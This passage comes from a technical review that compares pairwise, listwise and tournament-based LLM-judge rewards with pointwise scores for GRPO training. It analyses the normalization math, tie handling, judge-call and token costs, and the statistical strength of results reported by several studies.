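1. A program shuffles the rollouts and divides them into groups of G candidates.
2. The judge reads the question, the rubric and all the reports in a group, and selects exactly K_win winners.
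3. Each winner earns one point and advances to the next round, until few enough rollouts remain.
4. The program runs the whole tournament M times with new draws and adds up the points.

With G = 2 and K_win = 1, each tournament is an ordinary knockout with a pairwise judge. The champion earns 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semifinalists 1 each and the other four nothing. With G = 4 and K_win = 2, the judge is listwise. Four rollouts advance from the first round and two from the second, which is the last, so two earn 2 points, two earn 1 and four earn nothing.

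A single knockout rewards the top of the group far more than *ArenaRL*'s evenly spaced ranks do. The champion's advantage is 2.02 and the runner-up's is 1.07, while four of the eight rollouts get −0.83 even if they differ greatly in quality. Repeating the tournament separates these four, because they meet different opponents, and reduces the effect of an unlucky draw. Even if the judge never errs, the second-best rollout scores 2 points with probability 4/7, 1 point with probability 2/7 and 0 with probability 1/7, depending on when it meets the best. Over many repeats it averages 1.43 points, still well ahead of most of the group.

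Yang and colleagues then rescale the point totals s with min-max normalization:

r = (s − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total).

A small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. The best rollout gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are scaled linearly between them by their points. For example, totals of 9, 6, 3 and 1 become 1, 0.625, 0.25 and 0.

On its own, this rescaling has almost no effect on training, because GRPO's normalization cancels it, but it matters when the developer adds a second reward. Yang and colleagues add 1 point for a correctly formatted answer, so a format error always lowers the reward by the full gap between the best and worst reports. Without the rescaling, eight repeats of the knockout could produce gaps of up to 24 points, which would make a 1-point format reward almost irrelevant.

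### Ranking the whole group in one call

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a listwise judge that evaluates the whole group in one call. The judge reads the prompt, a principle that describes what to reward, and all the answers, which have neutral labels and appear in random order. It reasons about the answers, gives each a score from 1 to 5 and then ranks them from best to worst, with instructions to break ties between answers with the same score.

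The judge learned from about 4,000 lists that four other language models had scored and ranked. Its training reward penalizes ranking errors more heavily when the answers differ more in quality. If three answers deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. The reward also encourages the judge to keep its ranking consistent with its scores, but the two can still disagree, as they do in the paper's example where the principle calls for gentle teasing and the prompt is a question about how to steal a PlayStation.

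| Answer | Score | Place in the list | Advantage from score | Advantage from place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, and adds that stealing is a bad idea | 5 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Jokes and suggests legal alternatives | 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Refuses without humour | 1 | 3 | −1.26 | −0.45 |
| Jokes, then lists tools for the theft | 2 | 4 | −0.63 | −1.34 |

Rewards based on the scores would discourage the humourless refusal most, while rewards based on the list would discourage the advice on theft most. Yu, Zeng and colleagues used the judge as the only source of reward for a policy but don't specify whether that reward came from the scores or the list.

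Researchers disagree about whether a judge compares answers more accurately when it sees more of them at once. When Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained their judge on pairs instead of lists, its accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, but that benchmark consists of lists, which favours a judge trained on them. Jia and colleagues report that, for creative writing, showing the judge only two texts made its comparisons more accurate because additional texts were a distraction, but they give no figures.

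### Strict ranks discard margins

A strict ranking treats the gaps between neighbouring rollouts as equal. Suppose four rollouts, A to D, have true qualities of 9.0, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0. If a judge ranks them correctly, B gets an advantage of 0.45, although it is well below the group's average and only slightly better than D. Training would then make B more likely, whereas GRPO with the true qualities as rewards would make it less likely.

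Wang, Zhu and colleagues list this kind of sensitivity among the requirements for a good reward. They write that the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality, and argue that win counts meet this requirement because a much better answer beats more of the others. But in this example, a judge that never makes mistakes gives A only one more win than B, the same as B's lead over C. Win counts reflect the size of a quality difference only if other rollouts fall between the two answers, or if the judge sometimes gets close pairs wrong.

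Those errors can be useful because inconsistent verdicts on a pair indicate that the answers are close in quality. If the developer asks the judge about each pair many times and rewards each rollout by its share of all votes, a rollout that is only slightly better than another gets little more than half of the votes between them. The table shows the resulting advantages under Thurstone's model, with a comparison noise of 1.

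| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.73 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Strict ranks | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Share of votes | 1.72 | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.71 |

Vote shares almost recover the advantages that the true qualities would give. The majority rule in *RRC* discards the margin of each vote, so a 54% majority and a unanimous vote both count as one win. More votes make the majority verdicts more reliable, but they also bring the rewards closer to strict ranks, which is a disadvantage whenever the rollouts are unevenly spaced in quality.

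Vote shares can measure the margin between two responses only if the judge's verdicts vary on close pairs. On the close pairs where Yagubyan's judges never changed their verdict, eight votes would give no more information about the margin than one.

Once a judge has reasoned, the probability it assigns to its verdict tends to move close to certainty. Otherwise, this probability could in principle measure the margin between two responses in one call. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found similarly extreme probabilities in a pointwise judge that reasons before giving a label. About 88% of its probabilities for the positive label were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

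### Equal answers with full-size advantages

A strict ranking also produces large advantages when there is nothing to rank. Suppose all four rollouts are equally good and the judge picks a winner at random in each of the six pairs. There are 64 equally likely sets of verdicts:

- In 24 of them, the verdicts form a complete ranking, with advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.
- In another 24, two rollouts win twice and two win once, with advantages of 1 and −1.
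- In the remaining 16, one rollout wins or loses all its comparisons and gets an advantage of 1.73 or −1.73, while the others split their wins equally.

The advantages are never all zero, so the policy changes even when the verdicts contain no information. Over many prompts these random updates should partly cancel, but they add noise to training. If the judge instead chooses by some irrelevant feature, such as length, the updates all move the policy in the same direction.

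Allowing ties solves the problem if the judge declares a tie between equal answers. When all six pairs tie, every win rate is 0.5 and every advantage is zero. A developer can also record a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. This handles a judge that always picks the first answer, but it rarely helps when verdicts are random. Two random verdicts on a pair agree half of the time, so all six pairs tie in only 1 group in 64. In the other groups, GRPO enlarges any differences that remain. Several of the methods don't allow ties. *Tournament-GRPO* requires a fixed number of winners, *RewardAnything* instructs its judge to separate equal scores, and the repair in *RRC* always produces a strict order.

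Another remedy is to omit the division by the standard deviation, as in the variants of GRPO described earlier. Whether this works depends on the reward. In the next table, the judge casts eight votes per pair. If the four rollouts clearly differ in quality, every vote follows the order A, B, C, D. If they are equally good, the votes split almost evenly, and the rollouts receive 14, 13, 11 and 10 of a possible 24 votes.

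| Reward and group | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranks, clear differences | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |
| Strict ranks, equal answers | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |
| Vote shares, clear differences | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |
| Vote shares, equal answers | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.04, −0.08 |

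Omitting the division by the standard deviation doesn't help with strict ranks, because their standard deviation is the same in every group. All advantages shrink by the same factor, which a higher learning rate would undo. With vote shares, omitting the division makes the largest advantage in the group of equal answers one sixth as large as in the group with clear differences. Vote shares help little if the division is kept, because GRPO then scales up even the small gaps in the group of equal answers to full size.

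Min-max normalization would also defeat the purpose of removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It turns totals of 14, 13, 11 and 10 into 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the largest advantage would be 0.50 even without that division. A developer who wants groups with close totals to count for less has to avoid every step that stretches the rewards to a fixed range.

### Why the reward curve cannot show progress

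Developers often plot the average reward during training to see whether the policy is improving. With ranks or round-robin win rates, the average is always one half. After min-max normalization, the average can change, but only because the points are distributed differently within the group. For example, a single knockout tournament among eight reports always gives an average of 0.29, but running several tournaments on the same reports usually gives a different average. Yang and colleagues therefore use the reward curve only to check that the computation is working and measure progress on a separate benchmark.

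Anchors that come from the current policy have the same limitation, because they improve or deteriorate along with the rollouts. Fixed anchors, like those in *RRC*, avoid this. If the policy beats an average of three of eight anchors at the start and six later, its answers have improved relative to the same standard, according to the judge. The number of wins levels off once the policy beats nearly all the anchors, and it also rises if the policy has merely learned what the judge prefers.

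Jia and colleagues instead track their policy's progress with a separate reward model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues save the policy every 100 steps, compare each version's answers with GPT-4o's on 500 held-out prompts, and keep the version that does best.

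## Training experiments with scores and with comparisons

Of the training experiments, the one in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* comes closest to changing only the judge's format. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was both policy and judge. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The judge scored each answer alone, beside one randomly chosen answer (the anchor), in every pair, or in every group of three. It gave a score to every answer it read, and an answer's reward was the average of its scores.

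Larger models evaluated the trained policies. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4.1 did the same on ArenaHard 2.0, which has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, with intervals for ArenaHard.

| Judge reads | Scores per rollout | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
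|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 (5.8 to 7.1) | 6.9 (5.9 to 8.0) |
| One answer | 1 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 (4.6 to 6.1) | 12.4 (10.8 to 13.8) |
| Rollout and anchor | 2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 (5.5 to 7.1) | 13.9 (12.6 to 15.1) |
| All pairs | 14 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 (7.7 to 9.3) | 14.7 (13.3 to 16.5) |
| All triplets | 21 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 (9.2 to 11.1) | 13.1 (11.7 to 14.9) |

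Judging all pairs beat pointwise scoring in every column. The difference is clearest on the hard prompts, where the intervals are far apart and pointwise training did not improve the policy. On creative writing, where one would most expect comparison to help, the intervals overlap, and the lead of 2.3 points is barely larger than the combined uncertainty of about 2.0. The lead of 3.8 points on AlpacaEval is only suggestive, because the benchmark has 805 prompts and the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points. These uncertainties do not include variation between training runs.

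Triplets did best on the hard prompts but worse than pairs everywhere else, so showing the judge more answers at once had no consistent effect.

The policy also seems to have learned to write longer answers under every reward except the single-anchor one. AlpacaEval's evaluator tends to rate long answers higher, which is why the benchmark has a length-controlled win rate. Before training, the raw win rate was 1.7 points above the length-controlled one. After training, the gap was 6.1 points with pointwise scores, 5.3 with all pairs, 6.1 with triplets and 1.8 with one anchor.

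### Comparing or averaging

The all-pairs run changed the number of scores behind each reward as well as the format. Each rollout was compared with seven others in both orders, so its reward averaged 14 scores, while a pointwise reward was a single score. Averaging alone could account for much of the gain. In the earlier example of a judge whose errors are as large as the true differences in quality, an answer one standard deviation above its group's mean gets a positive advantage 86% of the time. Averaging 14 scores would raise this to nearly 100% if the errors were independent, and to about 93% if half of their variance came from a fixed bias for or against the answer.

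The run with one anchor hints at which explanation is right, because most of its rollouts received only two scores. Compared with pointwise scoring, it gained 0.9 points on the length-controlled rate, 1.0 on hard prompts and 1.5 on creative writing, but lost 3.4 on the raw rate. None of these differences is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Showing the judge a second answer therefore did little by itself, and clear gains appeared only when each reward pooled at least 14 scores. Training with a pointwise judge that scores every answer 14 times would distinguish between the two explanations.

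Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a related control that used only comparisons. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 open-ended prompts, with eight rollouts per group and judges trained on about 40,000 human preference labels. Their paper's headline result is a rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval. The 35.8% baseline also uses a pairwise judge, so the rise doesn't show that comparison beats scoring. The baseline's judge compares each rollout with the answer the policy gives when it always chooses its most probable next word, and the reward is the probability that the rollout is better. The next table gives the results for judges with 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before answering. GPT-5 was the final evaluator on AlpacaEval. WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, scores each answer separately.

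| Reward | Opponents per rollout | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a discriminative reward model | 0 | 33.2% | 49.8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 1 | 35.8% | 48.3 |
| Wins in a round-robin | 7 | 38.7% | 56.6 |
| Wins in a round-robin, 8 votes per pair | 7 | 40.0% | 57.8 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 8 | 39.4% | 58.1 |
| Wins against fixed anchors, 8 votes per pair | 8 | 41.3% | 59.8 |

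Most of the improvement over the baseline came from using more opponents, and the rest came from repeated votes. The round-robin with votes also included the cycle repair described earlier. In a separate test, removing that repair lowered the AlpacaEval result by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with the larger one.

To check whether the extra judge calls explained the gain, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the baseline as many calls as the rankings used. With the smaller judge, repeated votes on comparisons with the same reference answer reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.4% for the round-robin and 35.8% for anchors. Using different opponents therefore added three to four points over repeating one comparison. This fits the weakness of a single anchor described earlier, which repeated votes cannot fix. A pointwise score does not depend on one opponent,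 so averaged scores might have come closer to the rankings than the baseline did.

In the same test, the baseline reached 31.4% with a single query and 30.1% when it averaged the probabilities from several queries. Averaging should make a reward more precise, so a gap of about a point between two of these runs probably means very little.

The discriminative reward model is the only pointwise reward in the main experiment. The round-robin beat it by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval, but the two judges differ in more than format. The pairwise judge could write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its training data, unlike the discriminative model's, included people's written explanations of their preferences. Training a policy with the generative pointwise judge described earlier would have been a more useful comparison.

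### Judges that read different material

The largest reported gap between the formats is for agents that use tools to plan trips and write research reports. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on example trajectories, then continued with reinforcement learning. One run used their seeded knockout tournament for the reward, and two others used pointwise scores, one with GRPO and one with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that adjusts the probability of a whole answer at once. Qwen3-Max judged all three runs with the same rubrics. The tournament used groups of 16 rollouts for travel and writing, and 8 for research reports.

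For the two agent tasks, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each output with one from a strong proprietary model, and the reported win rate averages their verdicts. For writing, language models scored the texts on three public benchmarks.

| Task and measure | Before RL | GRPO, pointwise | GSPO, pointwise | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
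| Research reports, win rate among valid outputs | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research reports, share of valid outputs | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

The 25-point gap on travel planning is too large to be an accident of sampling with 250 test queries. But the pointwise judge read only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool calls. If a travel plan includes a train at 7:40, for example, only a judge that reads the tool calls can tell whether the agent ever searched for trains. The evaluators also read the trajectory, so the pointwise runs received no reward for part of what the evaluation measured.

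The extra material probably doesn't explain all of the tournament's lead over GRPO in the research results. The evaluators judged seven criteria separately, and if the extra material explained everything, the lead should be concentrated in the criteria that depend on the trajectory. The lead was 42 points on both the research plan and tool use, but it was also 34 on relevance and 50 on clarity, which a reader can assess from the report alone. This is only a rough check, because an evaluator that likes an agent's research process may also grade its prose more generously.

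A more serious problem is that the research win rates count only valid outputs. GRPO's policy produced a valid report for only 17 of the 100 test questions, and it usually failed on the others because it ran out of context. If missing reports count as losses, the win rates become about 64% for the tournament, 4% for GRPO and 5% for the policy before reinforcement learning, so by this measure GRPO made the agent slightly worse.

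Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pointwise scores failing to capture fine differences between trajectories. That explanation fits poorly, because a missing report is the easiest failure for any judge to notice, and low scores from a pointwise judge would have trained the policy to finish. It seems more likely that something else went wrong in the pointwise runs, such as a preference for long answers that pushed the agent past its context limit, which the researchers also mention.

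Writing is the fairest of the three tests, because it involves no tool calls and unfinished reports are not a problem in the same way. On writing, the tournament scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO on average and 8.2 points higher on literature and the arts. On open-ended questions, where scores depend mostly on what the model knows, the tournament scored 79.1, level with GRPO and a point below GSPO.

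Group size also had a large effect. On travel planning, the tournament's win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of sixteen. Win rates from studies with different group sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### Quality scores beside a format reward

Yang and colleagues tested the widest range of rewards. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote research reports using web search, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the reports against rubrics of five to seven items. The 72B model also scored the trained policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks.

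The pointwise judge either gave each report one overall score or scored every rubric item in a separate call. Dr. GRPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. GDPO is a variant that normalizes several rewards separately before combining them.

| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 32.13 | – |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
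| GRPO, score per rubric item | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Dr. GRPO, one overall score | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Dr. GRPO, score per rubric item | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| GDPO, score per rubric item | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockouts between two, five settings | 42.40 to 52.28 | 47.81 to 55.04 |
| Knockouts in groups of four, five settings | 41.17 to 49.99 | 46.04 to 55.09 |

After one pass over the training data, the win rate over all pairs was ahead of every pointwise reward. After two passes, GDPO, a pointwise method, was the strongest baseline, 0.14 points ahead of the all-pairs reward. The paper's abstract reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but this is the difference between the best tournament and the all-pairs reward.

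GDPO and GRPO with rubric items used the same kind of judge scores but finished 9.5 points apart. If that difference is real, how training combined the scores mattered more than whether the judge compared reports.

A likely reason is the 1-point format reward, which every method included. Suppose seven of eight reports have the right format and earn quality scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80. The eighth earns 0.75 but has a format error. With the format reward added, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is 0.33, nearly all of it due to the one format error. The best and worst of the seven correctly formatted reports then differ by only 0.30 in advantage. Stretching the quality scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding the format reward, as Yang and colleagues do with tournament points, raises that difference to 2.21.

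Tournament points and win rates both spread across most of the range from 0 to 1, so differences in quality remain large enough to matter when some rollouts have format errors. Raw pointwise scores may be closer together, in which case a format error can outweigh the differences between them. GDPO would prevent this if it also normalizes the format reward separately, which would explain why it caught up. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent advantage of comparison in the table comes from the scale of the rewards, and pointwise scores would gain the same benefit if they were rescaled within each group. The size of the effect depends on how often rollouts break the format, which probably happens most early in training.

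However, GDPO used more judge calls than the pairwise method, so a smaller budget does not explain its result. Scoring five to seven items for each of eight reports takes 40 to 56 calls, while comparing all pairs of reports took 28.

By contrast, GRPO with one overall score gained 6.5 points in the first epoch and lost them all in the second. Yang and colleagues warn that absolute scores can saturate as a policy learns to satisfy the easy parts of a rubric, and this run looks like an example. Dr. GRPO, which does not magnify small gaps between scores, kept its gains with the same kind of score.

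### How much one run can vary

Each figure in the last table comes from a single training run, and the tournament results suggest how much such figures can vary by chance. Repeating a tournament more often adds matches and should make the reward more precise, but scores did not rise steadily with the number of repeats. For knockouts between two reports, the second-epoch scores with one, two, three, four and eight repeats were 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8. Three repeats had scored best in the first epoch but scored worst in the second. With groups of four, eight repeats scored worst in the first epoch and best in the second.

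Yang and colleagues interpret these reversals as interactions between the tournament's design and the stage of training. Chance is a simpler explanation. In the second epoch, the ten tournament settings averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and the all-pairs reward, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the settings differed only by luck, the best of ten would typically score about 4.8 points above their average. The reported winner scored 3.3 points above it, so selecting the best of ten noisy runs could produce a lead as large as the reported 4.52 points.

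The tournaments' advantage over ordinary GRPO is better supported, because it recurred in separate runs. With a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, four tournament settings scored between 45.9 and 48.9 in the second epoch, while GRPO scored 39.2 with overall scores and 41.7 with rubric items. With a different training judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the tournaments scored between 49.3 and 55.8, while GRPO scored 39.0 with overall scores and 47.7 with rubric items. These runs did not include the stronger baselines, GDPO and the all-pairs reward, so they do not show whether the tournaments would beat those too.

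### Evaluators and training judges

Because a policy may simply learn what its training judge prefers, Yang and colleagues also had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct evaluate the first-epoch policies trained with the 72-billion-parameter judge. The policies trained on comparative rewards still scored higher, with 35.5 for all-pairs and between 38.6 and 43.1 for tournaments in groups of four, against 33.5 for GDPO, the best pointwise policy. But the all-pairs policy's lead over the best pointwise policy fell from 3.5 points to 2.0.

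GRPO with rubric items had been the best pointwise reward according to the training judge, but with the new evaluator it scored 24.2, the lowest of all the trained policies. Much of its gain was evidently specific to the training judge. The researchers repeated this evaluation three times and got almost identical results, but this measures the evaluator's consistency, not the variation between training runs.

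In the *ArenaRL* experiments, the training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators. The pointwise runs trained with it too, so they had the same chance to learn which responses it scored highly. But only the tournament trained the policy to win side-by-side comparisons, which the evaluators then used to test it. This match between training and evaluation may have favored the tournament, and the same concern applies to AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Some evidence counts against it. WildBench scores each text separately, as do the writing benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, and policies trained on comparisons led on these as well. In the *RRC* experiments, the round-robin led the discriminative reward model by 6.8 points on WildBench, on a scale from 0 to 100.

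Language models produced all of these policy rankings. Zhang and colleagues checked their evaluators against people on the travel and research tasks, and the two agreed on 73.9% of outcomes. That agreement supports the direction of a 25-point gap but is weaker evidence of its size, since people and models may disagree more often on one policy's outputs than on another's.

Alibaba, where part of the team works, has also tried the method on data from its mapping service, Amap. For open-ended requests, such as finding a quiet bar with a river view that is open after ten, the company's "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80%. Accuracy also improved on searches for specific places. Zhang and colleagues do not define the business metric or report results for a pointwise reward on the same data. The results are therefore evidence that tournament rewards can work in a commercial setting, but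 they do not show which format works better.

### Where scores kept up

Several results show pointwise rewards doing about as well as comparisons. Besides its prompted judge, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested Athene-RM-8B, a discriminative reward model. On creative writing, the policy trained with Athene-RM-8B reached 15.8% (13.8 to 17.7), similar to the 14.7% from judging all pairs. Athene-RM-8B was almost five times the size of the pairwise judge, so the result is weak evidence on how the two formats compare at equal size, but it shows that a pointwise reward can train a policy to write well. On the hard prompts, Athene-RM-8B did worse than the pairwise judge, with 4.3% against 8.5%.

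The choice of scorer mattered a great deal. Skywork-Reward-V2, which the researchers describe as the best public reward model on a standard benchmark, produced a policy that won only 8.4% on creative writing. Accuracy on labelled pairs appears to be a poor guide to which judge will produce the best policy, and the same paper found this for pointwise judges of mathematics. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge on another model's answers improved its accuracy on that model's answers, but the policies trained with it averaged 40.4% and 41.1% on competition problems, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained with the untrained judge. Only a judge trained on the policy's own answers led to a better result, 43.4%. A small benchmark advantage for pairwise or pointwise judges may therefore disappear in training.

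The differences can be small on tasks not used for training. Yang and colleagues also tested their policies on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. Policies trained with pointwise rewards scored between 48.2 and 50.6, the one trained with the all-pairs reward scored 51.7, and those trained with knockout tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5. The all-pairs reward led the best pointwise reward by only about one point, and the best tournament led it by about two.

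The experiment by Song and colleagues described earlier favoured a pointwise judge, although on examination questions with known answers.

The next table sets the closest contrast between scores and comparisons in each study beside the other differences that could have produced it.

| Study | Policy, judge and group size | Evaluator | Scores against comparisons | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
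| *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | Qwen3-1.7B as both; 8 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 40.1% against 43.9% on AlpacaEval (all pairs) | 14 scores per reward against 1 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained 8B judges; 8 | GPT-5 | 33.2% against 38.7% on AlpacaEval (round-robin) | Judge's architecture, reasoning and training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-Max; 16 or 8 | Qwen3-Max, Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.4% against 41.8% on travel planning (tournament) | Pointwise judge read only the answer |
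| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B; 8 | The training judge | 50.71 (GDPO) against 50.57 (all pairs), second epoch | Single runs; number of judge calls; weight of the format reward |

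## Judge calls, tokens and training time

In most of these experiments, the comparative rewards required far more judging than the pointwise scores they outperformed. Some of their advantage may come from this extra judging, which a developer could also have used for pointwise scoring.

### Calls for one group

Scoring a group of N rollouts takes N calls, or several times as many if the judge scores each rubric item separately. Comparing the rest of the group with an anchor takes N − 1 calls. A knockout also takes N − 1, because every match eliminates one rollout. Seeding the knockout with anchor comparisons brings the total to 2N − 2. A Swiss system has N/2 matches in each of about log₂ N rounds, and a round-robin has N(N − 1)/2 matches. A listwise judge like the one Yu and colleagues trained takes one call.

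| Scheme | Calls | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 8, both orders | N = 16, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one score | N | 8 | 16 | – | – |
| Pointwise, 5 to 7 rubric items | 5N to 7N | 40 to 56 | 80 to 112 | – | – |
| Anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 30 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 28 | 60 |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 24 | 64 |
| Round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 56 | 240 |
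| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

Going from 8 rollouts to 16 roughly doubles the judge calls for most schemes but more than quadruples them for a round-robin. Yang and colleagues repeat an unseeded knockout, which takes 7 calls per repeat for 8 rollouts. Their version with groups of four takes 3 calls per repeat, but the judge reads four reports per call.

### Tokens and waiting

A pairwise comparison uses more tokens than a pointwise score because it includes two answers. If the prompt and rubric take 300 tokens, each answer takes 700, and the verdict is a single word, a score takes about 1,000 tokens and a comparison about 1,700. For eight answers, pointwise scoring takes about 8,000 tokens and a round-robin about 47,600. The round-robin therefore makes 3.5 times as many calls but uses about six times as many tokens. As answers get longer, the token ratio approaches seven, because each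 answer is scored once but appears in seven comparisons. One listwise call would take about 5,900 tokens, fewer than pointwise scoring, because it includes the prompt and rubric only once.

If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it writes 4,000 for the eight scores and 14,000 for the round-robin. Writing a token takes longer than reading one, because the model writes tokens one at a time.

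A judge may not need to read the whole transcript. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, removing tool interactions, which made up about half of each coding transcript, barely changed the pairwise judge's error (0.17 against 0.18). Removing them from cybersecurity transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, so a developer would have to test each kind of task before shortening its transcripts.

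All 28 matches of a round-robin among eight responses can run at once, but a seeded knockout has four consecutive stages, the anchor comparisons and then three rounds. If every call takes two seconds and the judge's server has spare capacity, the round-robin takes two seconds and the knockout takes eight. On a fully loaded server, the knockout is faster because it has half as many matches and the time depends mainly on the total number of tokens.

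### Hours of training

The table gives the judge calls per query that Yang and colleagues list, the training hours they measured, and the score on Deep Research Bench after the first epoch.

| Reward | Calls per query | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 |
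| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 |

The pointwise row is misleading because only two of the five methods make 8 calls per query. The other three score five to seven rubric items in separate calls, so the true average is between 27 and 37 calls, about as many as the round-robin makes. Yet the pointwise runs finished in about an eighth of the time. Each comparison call includes two reports instead of one, but that could explain at most a twofold difference.

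Waiting between rounds doesn't explain the gap either, since the round-robin has no rounds and was the slowest. Going from one knockout to four added 21 calls per query but only 13.4 hours, or about 4.5 hours per knockout. If the first knockout also took 4.5 hours, about 55 hours remain for writing the reports and updating the policy. The pointwise runs took 11.48 hours for that work and their own judging combined.

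Something other than the number of calls must have slowed the comparative runs. The policies may have written longer reports or searched more, or the program may have sent comparisons to the judge less efficiently. Yang and colleagues do not break down the hours, so their table is poor evidence of how much time comparison itself takes.

Four knockouts and the round-robin are easier to compare because both use 28 comparisons. Four knockouts took 18% less time and reached almost the same score. The researchers emphasize three knockouts, which took 24% less time than the round-robin and scored 6 points more, but the earlier analysis of their results suggests that chance could produce that difference in score.

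GDPO, the best pointwise method, reached 50.71 after the second epoch. If it took the average pointwise time, it needed about 21 hours to do so, while the round-robin needed 88.59 hours to reach 46.25. GDPO makes more calls than the average pointwise method, so it probably took longer than that.

### Whether cheaper tournaments rank as well

Zhang and colleagues trained a travel-planning agent with each of five formats, using groups of eight and judging every match in both orders.

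| Format | Judge calls per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 56 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout ranks rollouts almost as accurately as the round-robin with half the calls. The win rates are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. With 250 test queries, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 4. (The true errors may be somewhat smaller, because every policy answered the same queries.) The observed gap is 0.4 points, but the true difference could therefore be several points in either direction. The 4.7-point gap between the seeded knockout and the anchor could also be due to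 chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

The results by task are another reason for caution. The seeded knockout's whole lead over the anchor came from the 50 queries about finding nearby places, where it won 69.9% against the anchor's 41.3%. On the other four kinds of task, the anchor was slightly ahead on average, at 24.4% against 23.2%. A more direct test would rank the same groups of rollouts with both methods and count how often the rankings agree.

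A larger group may be a better use of the calls that a knockout saves. The seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons with 16 rollouts, and the policy trained with it won 41.8% of the time. That is 9 percentage points more than with a round-robin among eight rollouts, which takes 28 comparisons. But the policy has to generate twice as many rollouts, which may take more compute than the judging for agents that search and use tools.

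### Tokens and benchmark scores

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, spend more on each pair. Their judge compares every pair of rollouts separately on each rubric item, which gives every rollout one win rate per item. The method gives more weight to items on which the rollouts differ and which don't duplicate other items, and combines these weights with the importance assigned when the rubric was written. It then builds two reference profiles from the weighted win rates, one from the best value on each item and one from the worst. The reward is

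r = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻),

where D⁺ is the rollout's distance from the best profile and D⁻ its distance from the worst. In an example with eight love poems, the strongest poem has distances of 0.013 and 0.232, so its reward is 0.95.

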